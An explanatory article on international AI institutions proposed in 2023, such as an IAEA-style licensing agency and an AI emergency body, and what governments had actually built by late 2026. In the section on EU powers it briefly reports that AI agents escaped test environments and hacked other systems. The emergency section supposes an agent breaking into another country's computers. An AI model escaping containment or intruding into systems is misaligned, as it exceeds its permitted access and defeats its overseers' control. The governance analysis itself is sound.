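# International AI Institutions Proposed Before 2024 That Were Never Built

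## What was proposed in 2023 and what was built

International AI institutions are organizations through which states jointly study, regulate, develop or share artificial intelligence. In 2023 scholars, AI companies and political leaders proposed many new ones for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some of what they proposed now exists. The United Nations has a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, governments hold regular AI summits, and nine countries and the European Union run a network of institutes that compare methods for testing models. Four kinds of proposed organization did not yet exist in late 2026: an agency that licenses frontier AI or enforces limits on it, a body for AI emergencies, a project in which several states build frontier AI together, and an organization that spreads the benefits of frontier AI to states without it.

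### Why 2023 produced so many proposals

*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) links the surge of interest in international AI institutions to the commercial release of systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT in late 2022 and early 2023, and to the cross-border risks of such systems. One early and prominent proposal came in spring 2023, when OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea soon afterwards, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and other authors followed with their own designs. *Global AI governance* also counts Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, among the leaders who wanted a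 new international body.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave the reasoning in some detail that July. Its eleven authors included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The paper argued that people anywhere can use or misuse a model trained in one country, so a government that regulates only its own developers is still exposed to risks from foreign models. Governments also see AI as a source of national advantage and may regulate too little for fear of falling behind. The paper cited estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years, which would eventually put dangerous capabilities within reach of many more actors. It also noted that many of the societies that could gain most from AI lacked the money, infrastructure and training to use it.

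Three existing organizations turn up again and again as templates.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, sets nuclear standards and runs safeguards, which use inspections and records to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also keeps a bank of nuclear fuel, so some authors cite it as a model for sharing a dangerous technology as well as controlling it.

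CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental laboratory whose member states pool money and scientists for physics experiments too large for most of them to run alone. Advocates of a "CERN for AI" want countries to pool resources in the same way, but disagree about whether to use them for safety research or for building AI.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets civil aviation standards and monitors whether states adopt and, in some cases, enforce them. According to Ho and colleagues, its leverage comes from market access, because states bar flights from jurisdictions that lack its certification.

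### Seven models and 49 proposals

In September 2023, Maas and Villalobos reviewed this literature in *International AI Institutions* and sorted it into seven models, each defined by the job an organization would do. They counted 49 proposals for new AI institutions, along with 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 that they considered neglected. Some of the 49 proposals were already years old. One, for a treaty on emerging technologies, dates from 2013. In 2018, France and Canada proposed an intergovernmental panel on AI, which eventually became the Global Partnership on AI, a looser grouping that supports research and policy work.

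Ho and colleagues instead began by listing eight functions that might be needed internationally, from supporting safety research to controlling inputs such as chips, and then grouped them into four possible bodies. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced systems and widen access to them, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical safety. The table compares these four bodies with the seven models.

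| Model | Job | Precedents often cited | Counterpart in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Give governments a shared account of the evidence | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Political consensus | Bring states to agree on principles and norms | G7, OECD | None |
| Policy coordination | Align national rules and help states apply them | ICAO, World Trade Organization | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
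| Enforcement | Stop dangerous development or spread by means of licences, inspections or bans | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance |
| Emergency response | Warn of incidents and coordinate the response | Financial Stability Board | None |
| Joint research | Pool money and researchers in one project | CERN | AI Safety Project |
| Benefit distribution | Give access to people and states without it | Gavi (the vaccine alliance), the IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

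The institutions Ho and colleagues proposed match Maas and Villalobos's models only loosely in places. The AI Safety Project would study how to make advanced models reliable and hard to misuse, which is a narrower task than building a frontier model. Ho and colleagues assigned the building of frontier AI to the Collaborative, along with the distribution of access. They did not propose a dedicated emergency body, and few others did. Many proposals were for enforcement bodies, and Maas and Villalobos found that a large part of the literature referred in some way to an "IAEA for AI".

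Ho and colleagues also rated how well each function would serve four goals, with a yes, a maybe or a no. For the goal of safe development and use, they gave a yes to building scientific consensus, setting standards and helping states apply them. Monitoring compliance, controlling inputs, distributing access, jointly developing frontier AI and conducting safety research each received only a maybe. Joint development did not get a yes for any of the four goals. The institutions that governments later built match these ratings fairly closely but not perfectly, since monitoring got a yes for managing geopolitical risk and distributing access got one for spreading beneficial technology. The match may also mean only that scholars and governments both find modest functions easier to endorse.

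### What the authors expected to happen

Most of these authors were proposing institutions, not predicting that they would be built, so the absence of any particular body does not prove them wrong. Ho and colleagues described roles that existing or new institutions could fill, left open whether the conditions for success would arise, and did not argue that their grouping was the most promising. Maas and Villalobos concluded that most proposals were vague and did not work out the features an institution would need. With 49 designs for seven kinds of job, most designs were bound to come to nothing, so the question is why some of the jobs were not done at all.

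It is hard to find a confident prediction in this literature that any of the unbuilt institutions would be created. Perhaps the closest is a remark by Maas and Villalobos that the climate of 2023 seemed "potentially more supportive" of landmark institutions than earlier years had been, given statements from governments, international organizations and the AI industry. They immediately warned, however, that states now tend to extend existing norms or adapt existing institutions instead of founding new ones, and that proposals that draw analogies with organizations set up decades ago often underestimate how much has changed.

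Researchers had already published doubts about particular designs by then. Maas and Villalobos cite Drexel and Depp, who thought that oversight as intense as the IAEA's would be too difficult to negotiate for AI even if it worked technically. Daniel Dewey, who had raised the possibility of a joint international project with a monopoly on hazardous AI development, conceded that it might be politically intractable. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* suggests that a project among like-minded advanced states might work better than a CERN-like organization under the UN, because a handful of countries and companies hold most AI capabilities.

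By spring 2024, actual forecasts had appeared, and they suggested that a single strong organization was unlikely. The Carnegie Endowment paper, published that March, said the search for one institutional solution had faded in less than a year. It predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with none in authority over the others. It said that some functions might need entirely new institutions, but that governments would more commonly adapt old ones. It also said that binding treaties would be impossible for many AI issues in the short and medium term. Roberts and colleagues were more sceptical, seeing "only a slim possibility" of establishing several new institutions through a strong democratic procedure, and recommended better coordination among existing ones.

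These forecasts have held up well so far, but they were made after the first AI summit and the first report of the UN's advisory body on AI, when it was already easier to see where AI governance was heading. They also concerned the general shape of AI governance, and neither included a probability for any of the four missing bodies.

### What governments created

The new bodies fall under the first three models. Both UN bodies stem from a September 2024 recommendation by the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI. Member states committed to them that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly approved them by consensus in August 2025, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The summits and the network of institutes developed outside the UN.

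| Body | Model | Began | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Scientific consensus | August 2025 | Preliminary report in July 2026, first thematic brief in September 2026 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Political consensus | August 2025 | First session in Geneva in July 2026, second due in New York in May 2027 |
| AI summit series | Political consensus | November 2023 | Summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India, with Geneva next in June 2027 |
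| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Policy coordination | November 2024 | First guidance document on best practice in testing, July 2026 |

Of the institutions that were built, the scientific panel is the closest to a 2023 proposal. Ho and colleagues had suggested that their commission might copy the IPCC's rule of being relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the panel works under almost the same rule. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity, and it covers non-military uses of AI. UN bodies do not review or approve its findings, the panel wrote when it announced its first brief (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of its two co-chairs, co-wrote the Ho paper. According to Tanner,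 Kerry and colleagues (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026), the co-chairs declined to add policy recommendations to the preliminary report because they thought that would politicize the panel's work.

The Global Dialogue is the broadest of the four. All 193 UN member states may take part, and people from more than 170 countries came to the first session in Geneva, according to the Swiss broadcaster La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The United States had spoken against global governance of AI when the UN launched the Dialogue, but it sent a White House adviser to speak at the session. The main written product was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), universal membership gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard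 for states to get past the lowest common denominator. Maas and Villalobos had noted the same worry about such forums three years earlier.

The summits are smaller, and no permanent organization runs them. At the first, in Britain, 28 nations agreed to commission an expert report on the state of the science, so the series has contributed to the scientific model as well as the political one.

The network of institutes has changed its name and, somewhat, its emphasis. At its founding, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes aimed at "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance". In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in the title with measurement and evaluation. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), a British government press release, announced the change. The network's first guidance document covers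 topics such as how to choose a benchmark and how to get a model to show its full abilities during a test. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members, including the United States but not China. Common testing methods may make it easier for regulators to agree later. But the network coordinates measurement more than regulation, and it does not certify national rules as some of the 2023 proposals for policy coordination envisaged.

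### When a body fills a role

Many of these organizations do part of the job of a proposed body, so it is easy to argue that almost any of the missing bodies already exists, or that none of the existing ones counts. Ho and colleagues allowed for existing institutions to take on the roles they described, so an old agency could fill one if it had a new mandate. A new organization might not, even with an impressive title.

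A body fills a role if its founding mandate gives it that job for frontier AI, it has the powers or money to do the job, the states where companies build frontier AI take part, and its work is under way.

The mandate condition excludes general forums that only discuss a subject. A summit where leaders talk about AI accidents is not an emergency body, because nobody has charged it with responding to them. How much power or money is enough depends on the institution's job. A scientific panel needs only a secretariat, willing experts and protection from political editing. A licensing agency needs the authority to refuse a licence, and a joint frontier project needs computing power on the scale of the leading companies.

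Participation matters because AI development is so concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report the UN panel's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. An organization of every other country would cover about a tenth of that computing power. But not every country has to join. Roberts and colleagues thought that agreement between China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to mitigate the key risks, leaving aside questions of legitimacy.

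The IAEA's history shows why founding an organization isn't enough. The agency was established in 1957 but adopted its first safeguards document only in 1961. It took a leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons after states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and it gained wider verification powers in 1997. Maas and Villalobos cite this history as a reason to doubt that an AI agency modeled on the IAEA would mature fast enough. The four conditions are demanding, since the IAEA itself would have failed them in its first years.

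Of the new AI bodies, the scientific panel comes closest to meeting all four conditions. It has the mandate, a secretariat and published work, but its remit lasts three years and outside experts have only a limited view of how frontier companies manage risk internally. The Global Dialogue includes nearly every state, but the General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session. The network of institutes includes the United States but not China. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries agreed to establish in Shanghai in July 2026, includes China but no Western state. Each of these bodies fills a role at most in part, and the condition it fails is evidence about what stood in the way. A forum that is open to every state but has no powers suggests a different obstacle from an organization that has a charter but lacks the country with most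 of the computing power.

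## An agency to license, inspect and enforce

An enforcement agency would have the power to stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous frontier model. States would first agree on a threshold above which the rules apply. Developers, or the owners of the chips they use, would register with a regulator, and inspectors would check what the developers were doing. A regulator would then grant or refuse permission to train or release each model, and developers who went ahead without permission would be punished. The proposals differ mainly over whether an international agency or a national regulator does the inspecting and licensing, and over what happens to a state that refuses to take part.

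### Three designs

The best-known design came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" eventually. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether they met safety standards, and limit how widely developers deployed them. They gave no figure for the threshold and did not say what would happen to a developer that disobeyed. They expected to get there in stages. Companies could start by voluntarily adopting some of what the agency might one day require, and individual countries could then make it law.

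OpenAI was more specific about what the agency should not regulate. Companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. OpenAI thought the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, so the products it was then selling would have been exempt. It also wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and let individual countries decide other matters, such as what an AI may say. OpenAI was asking for strict control of systems that nobody had yet built. The proposal would have placed little burden on the company at the time, though that does not make it insincere, since any threshold has to exempt something.

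Three months later, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an organization that would inspect governments instead of companies. Their International AI Organization would set minimum standards together with national regulators and certify states that met them. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, a state would have to write the standards into its law and show that it could enforce them. The organization would leave penalties to other states, which would ban imports of AI products from uncertified states and of any goods with such AI in their supply chain. They could also refuse to export chips to uncertified states.

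The scheme borrows from ICAO's reliance on market access, from shipping, and from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards and lists countries that don't meet them.

Trager and colleagues also described a stronger version, in which a state must put the trade restrictions into its own law before it can get a certificate. Governments usually need political will to punish a state that breaks an agreement, and each would rather leave the job to someone else. In the stronger version, the restrictions apply by default, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. Trager and colleagues conceded that this version would be harder to launch, and thought that if a few large markets left, or perhaps only one, others might drop the restrictions too.

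PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, proposes an international agency that would license training directly. The proposal dates from 2023 or earlier, and the October 2024 version calls for a treaty signed by every UN member state. Developers would need the agency's approval for each training run above a set size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each deployment would also need approval, after tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers could train general models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 only if they could guarantee safety. PauseAI accepts that this guarantee may be impossible, in which case the ban on training such models would be permanent.

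| Step | OpenAI | Trager and colleagues | PauseAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability or resources, no figure | Computing power used in training | Model size for approval; GPT-4's level for the ban |
| Registration | Tracking of computing power and energy use | Licences for developers and data centres | Tracking of chips, among other methods |
| Inspection | International authority | National regulators, whom the organization audits | International agency tests models |
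| Permission | Authority can restrict deployment | National regulators license training and deployment | International agency approves training and deployment |
| Penalty for an uncooperative state | None specified | Loss of trade in AI products and chips | None specified |

The most detailed plan for direct licensing came later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organization that wants to halt work on superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and sit on its executive council. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is less complete. It would ban developing systems above a limit on computing power, but leaves the agency that enforces the ban to later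 negotiations.

### From the threshold to the penalty

Most of these designs measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Trager and colleagues suggested requiring a licence above about 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit larger ones. PauseAI sets its threshold for models beyond GPT-4 at 10²⁵ FLOP and adds other tests based on size and expected capability.

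The proposals would have treated the same models differently. According to Scher and colleagues, training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Their treaty would have prohibited both, while Trager and colleagues would have required a licence for each. Both fall below PauseAI's figure of 10²⁵ but are large enough to need approval from its proposed agency.

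Any fixed threshold also goes out of date, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same computing power. Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold over time, but noted that the organization might need to know how efficient the best algorithms were, which companies keep secret. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) calls the point at which a policy stops being effective the "enforcement breaking point". As the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities falls, more actors can break an agreement. PauseAI expects that somebody will eventually be able to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars or less. It suggests considering limits on publishing training algorithms and on improving hardware. Such limits would affect far more than the few companies that need a licence at first.

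Trager and colleagues sketched rules that would extend registration to the owners of chips. Data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a licence. Their operators would account for every such chip they bought, report customers who trained frontier models, and refuse to rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Scher and colleagues go much further. They would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many small companies and university laboratories.

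An inspector who examines a frontier company closely enough to judge its safety will probably learn trade secrets about how it builds its models. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to obtain nuclear technology, and for this reason they would leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the international organization to monitor its companies instead. Article IV of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give an international agency direct access. Before a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start, the agency would receive all the training code and supervised access to all the data, and it could refuse permission if its staff did not get enough access to the data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one drawback of their agreement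 is that verification could leak sensitive information.

Trager and colleagues describe a fairly ordinary regulatory process for granting permission. The developer tells its national regulator in advance how it will train the model, with what data and on which hardware. The developer or a third party then assesses the risks. The regulator can also check that the run took place on the hardware the developer named, and can require security measures to prevent the model from being copied once it is in use. OpenAI mentioned licences only as a burden that should not apply to smaller models, and did not say whether the authority it proposed could refuse a training run.

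Most proposals are vague about punishment. The IAEA refers violations to the UN Security Council, but Trager and colleagues considered that process too slow and too political for AI and proposed relying on trade instead. Scher and colleagues would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and would directly disrupt a forbidden project if these failed.

### A model from an uncertified state

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model in a small country that has joined none of these schemes, then tries to sell access in countries that have joined.

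Under OpenAI's design, the company could freely sell a model below the capability threshold. The authority would want to inspect a model above the threshold and might limit its deployment, but the home government has never agreed to admit inspectors, and OpenAI did not say how they would get in. The importing countries could refuse an uninspected model, but they would have to decide that for themselves.

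Under jurisdictional certification, importing countries would reject the model without examining it because its home state has no certificate, even if the model were safe. They would also refuse goods that another company had made with it. If the export controls were in force too, the developer would have trouble buying chips for its next model. These restrictions would give it a strong reason to press its government to seek certification. Meanwhile, it could sell at home and in other uncertified states. It might also reach customers in certified states over the internet, because software is harder to control than physical goods, as Trager and colleagues admit.

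PauseAI's proposed agency would have stopped the company earlier, because the company would have needed its approval before starting the training run. But the plan assumes that every UN member has signed the treaty, and it has no procedure for a developer in a state that hasn't. Scher and colleagues plan for such a state. The model exceeds their limit, so the coalition would have tried to keep chips out of the country and put pressure on its government well before the company had a model to sell.

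The small size of the uncertified state in this example matters a great deal. If it were the United States, an import ban would cut the certified states off from many of the best models. Trager and colleagues expected certification to become very desirable if most large markets demanded it, but they did not show that those markets would keep up the ban when it hurt them more than the state they were trying to influence. Each design therefore depends on the leading AI states. OpenAI and PauseAI need them to admit inspectors, and Trager and colleagues need them to be among the certified states.

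### Objections and replies

Most critics objected to the comparison with nuclear weapons. *International AI Institutions* summarizes several of their arguments. Drexel and Depp doubt that states could negotiate IAEA-style oversight, an objection that applies most clearly to the designs of OpenAI and PauseAI. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA's inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty check the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. This strengthens the objection, because an AI agency would have to begin with the states that have the most advanced AI and are best able to refuse oversight.

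Certification is a partial reply because it does not depend on a treaty that grants an organization special powers, national regulators rather than foreign inspectors would inspect the companies, and a small group of states could start it and admit others later. But each state would have to trust the organization's judgement of a rival's regulator. Trager and colleagues concede that the permanent members of the Security Council have more divergent interests over AI than over nuclear power or aviation. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the states with the most advanced AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, while keeping a voice for the others.

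Another critic, Stewart, argued that inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material. He saw a better model in the IAEA's advisory missions, in which outside experts assess how well prepared a country's regulators are. This is a good argument against copying the IAEA exactly, but his alternative is close to what Trager and colleagues proposed.

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, also compares AI with nuclear energy. Nuclear energy involves specific materials, and states control much of what is needed to produce it. Nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and the body expected AI weapons to be neither. The usual reply is that inspectors could monitor chips instead of uranium. Scher and colleagues stress that frontier training needs thousands of specialized, expensive chips from a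 concentrated supply chain, which gives inspectors something physical to count.

Experts still disagreed about this in late 2026. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). A month later, Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Both may be right if control is feasible while frontier training needs thousands of chips, but becomes much harder once it no longer does.

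The advisory body had doubts about the aviation model too. Aviation is a mature technology, and its civilian uses are easy to separate from its military ones, which is not true of general-purpose AI. Trager and colleagues had tried to avoid this difficulty by leaving out military AI, arguing that private companies lead the field and that arms control would take longer. The exclusion makes agreement easier but leaves a large gap, because a government could remove a project from the scheme by taking it over for military purposes.

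Trager and colleagues also cited results from other industries. The share of countries that complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, and civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers. These figures are encouraging but limited evidence. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has declined, and aircraft would have become safer over those 75 years with or without ICAO. The compliance figure is more relevant because it suggests that states will change their laws to avoid a bad rating.

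A state that loses trade because of an import ban may also bring a legal complaint of protectionism. Trager and colleagues argue that world trade agreements allow restrictions for safety and for essential security, as long as the restrictions are not arbitrary or a disguised barrier to trade. A ban that applied the same published standard to every country would be easier to defend than one aimed at a particular rival.

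Kaushik and Korda compared indiscriminate regulation of AI to regulating the concept of nuclear fission. This criticism does not apply to most of the proposals, which set thresholds and leave the great majority of AI alone. It applies more to the proposal by Scher and colleagues, which would restrict research into better algorithms as well as large training runs.

Howard's objection is harder to answer, because it would apply even to an agency that worked. He argued that central control over frontier models would favour already powerful companies and criminals willing to steal the models, and would have seriously illiberal effects. OpenAI's exemption for smaller models and the role of national regulators in certification both weaken this objection, but neither helps a new company that wants to compete at the frontier. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would create some openings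 for authoritarian rule, but they think the current course creates more. Whether that risk is worth taking depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is without an agency, and experts differ widely on that.

### The UN Advisory Body's verdict

Under its terms of reference, the UN Advisory Body had to consider a new international agency. In September 2024, after consultations around the world, it concluded that the case for an agency with powers to monitor, verify and enforce "has not been made thus far". It added that member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organization.

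The body did not very clearly separate these two findings, one about the merits of an agency and the other about politics. It said it was mindful of what the UN could realistically achieve within a year. It recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat instead of an agency. The office would support the scientific panel and the policy dialogue and help the UN's many organizations work together. The body's members reached a majority consensus, so some may have disagreed on this point.

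The body did not rule an agency out. It thought that states might need one if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, and described some circumstances that could justify reconsidering. It listed functions that such an agency could have:

- developing and spreading standards and norms for AI safety;
- monitoring systems that could threaten international peace and security, or cause grave breaches of human rights or humanitarian law;
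- receiving and investigating reports of incidents and misuse, and reporting serious breaches;
- verifying that states and others meet their international obligations;
- coordinating accountability, emergency responses and remedies for harm after safety incidents;
- promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses of AI.

Licensing is not on this list. The body offered the list only as possibilities and mentioned enforcement powers elsewhere, but the agency it imagined looks more like an inspector and coordinator than a licensing authority. It also warned that if states waited for a threat to appear, their response might come too late. This warning is hard to reconcile with its decision to postpone the agency, though the body argued that continued scientific assessment and policy dialogue would keep the world from being taken by surprise.

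### The nearest substitutes in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers over AI of any existing body that covers more than one country. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). The Commission may soon use these powers. In early December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

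The Commission has a mandate, real powers and work under way, which are three of the four conditions for filling the role, at least within Europe. It does not meet the fourth, participation, because neither the United States nor China belongs to the EU, although their companies come under its rules when they sell there. Its powers also take effect later than a licence would. An agency that licensed training runs would have had a say before the companies' internal testing began, whereas some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts that testing beyond the EU law's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

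The European system also differs from jurisdictional certification. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that the AI Act would apply only to companies that put products on the EU market, and that the EU was unlikely to make access easier for companies from countries with equivalent rules. In the example of the small uncertified state, the Commission could examine the model and keep it out of Europe if it broke the rules. But a safe model could enter whatever the laws of its home country, so that country's government would have no particular reason to regulate. European rules may still spread, because international companies sometimes choose to follow the strictest rules everywhere for simplicity.

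National institutes do another part of the job. By 2024 Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU had set up AI governance institutes or offices, according to the UN Advisory Body. Those that test frontier models produce the kind of evidence a licensing authority would need. But showing that a model is dangerous does not give an institute the power to refuse a licence, and each institute answers to its own government. The institutes are more useful as a foundation for certification than for international licensing. Trager and colleagues expected the leading AI states to adopt licensing, or something close to it, within a few years, and an international organization would have little to certify if they did not.

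There are many draft treaties, but none is close to adoption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the technology behind them, found that international proposals were still concepts or in early negotiation. One of its examples is Belfield's plan to combine an agency modelled on the IAEA with a chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the review, the proposals depend on technical tools that governments cannot yet rely on. Scher and colleagues believed their draft agreement would have been technically sufficient if states had adopted it in 2025, but said the political will did not exist.

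Political interest grew sharply in September 2026, when Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world had governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and had to do so again. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. A candidate for UN secretary-general also called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

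The most important official proposal came on September 22, when leaders and ministers of 21 countries joined the European Commission in a statement on frontier AI. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, they asked for mandatory testing of models before release and risk assessment by outside experts. They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities crossed agreed thresholds. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign, although the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

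Four days later Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions but leaves much of the detail for later. He added that the world might need an institution with some of the functions of the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). But he thought it was too late to call for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake for companies that already had frontier models. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also called for a common international legal framework.

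These proposals revive the idea of an international body that checks compliance, which the UN Advisory Body had set aside two years earlier, and this time they come from governments. They still fall short of an enforcement agency, because the joint statement calls only for states to consider a new body, and the tasks it lists for that body do not include issuing licences or punishing breaches. The countries behind it have little of the world's computing power, but a group that included the EU, Canada and Australia would be a large market. Trager and colleagues thought that a small group of states could start a certification scheme and let others join later. To use its market as leverage, such a group would have to be willing to shut out American and Chinese models, which the September statement did not propose.

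## A body for AI emergencies

An emergency body would start work after something had gone wrong, for example when an AI agent had broken into another country's computers or criminals had stolen a dangerous model. It would find out what had happened, warn the governments at risk and help them respond together. It would not have to forbid anything, so it would need less authority than a licensing agency, which would try to stop dangerous models before anyone could use them. That might have made it fairly easy for governments to create, but Maas and Villalobos reviewed so few proposals of this kind in *International AI Institutions* that hardly anyone had criticized them.

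### Six steps, and where they come from

Handling an AI emergency takes six steps: detect an incident, grade its severity, notify other states, assess the cause, coordinate a response, and declare the emergency over. Other fields have procedures for all of them. The proposals that Maas and Villalobos reviewed mostly cited the Financial Stability Board, which watches for weaknesses in the world's financial system, and the notices that Interpol sends to police forces. The review itself suggested two precedents that nobody had yet applied to AI, the World Health Organization's emergency declaration and the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. These are more useful because their procedures are much more detailed.

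**Detection.** Under the International Health Regulations, the treaty behind its declarations, the WHO can act on news stories and other unofficial information about an outbreak, and ask the government concerned to confirm them, without waiting for that government to report it. Other countries can sometimes detect a nuclear accident from its fallout. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. AI incidents are often harder to see from outside. The victim of an intrusion may not realize that an AI agent was responsible, while the agent's developer has logs that would show it. An AI emergency body would therefore depend heavily on companies for information.

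Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of spreading to other countries, and it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO's director-general, advised by a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare an international emergency. An AI version would need its own criteria, such as whether the system is still running and whether other countries use it. The method would suit AI well because a government can assess such criteria before anyone knows the cause.

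**Notification.** The 1986 convention, which states adopted five months after Chernobyl, contains the clearest duty to notify. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that could cross a border in amounts that matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happens must immediately tell the states that may be affected, directly or through the IAEA, what happened, when and where. It must then send further details, including the known or presumed cause, and answer questions. Every member names a contact point that others can reach at any hour. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

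This duty would be harder to assign for AI. A reactor stands in one country, but a company in one country may develop a model that runs on servers in a second and does damage in a third. A convention on AI incidents would probably have to place the duty on the developer's home state, and perhaps also on the state where the servers are.

The nuclear convention relies on the state that had the accident to explain it. Governments might not accept that for AI, because an affected state would want to know whether the cause was a malfunction, a criminal or a deliberate attack by the government giving the explanation.

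The international bodies mostly leave emergency response to national authorities. An Interpol red notice asks police worldwide to find and provisionally arrest a wanted person, but each country decides what legal force the notice has. The Financial Stability Board brings together central banks, finance ministries and regulators, but cannot compel any of them. The WHO's emergency recommendations do not bind governments either. In an AI emergency, companies and national agencies would have to take the practical measures, which might include shutting down a model, cancelling the passwords it had obtained and repairing the flaw it had used.

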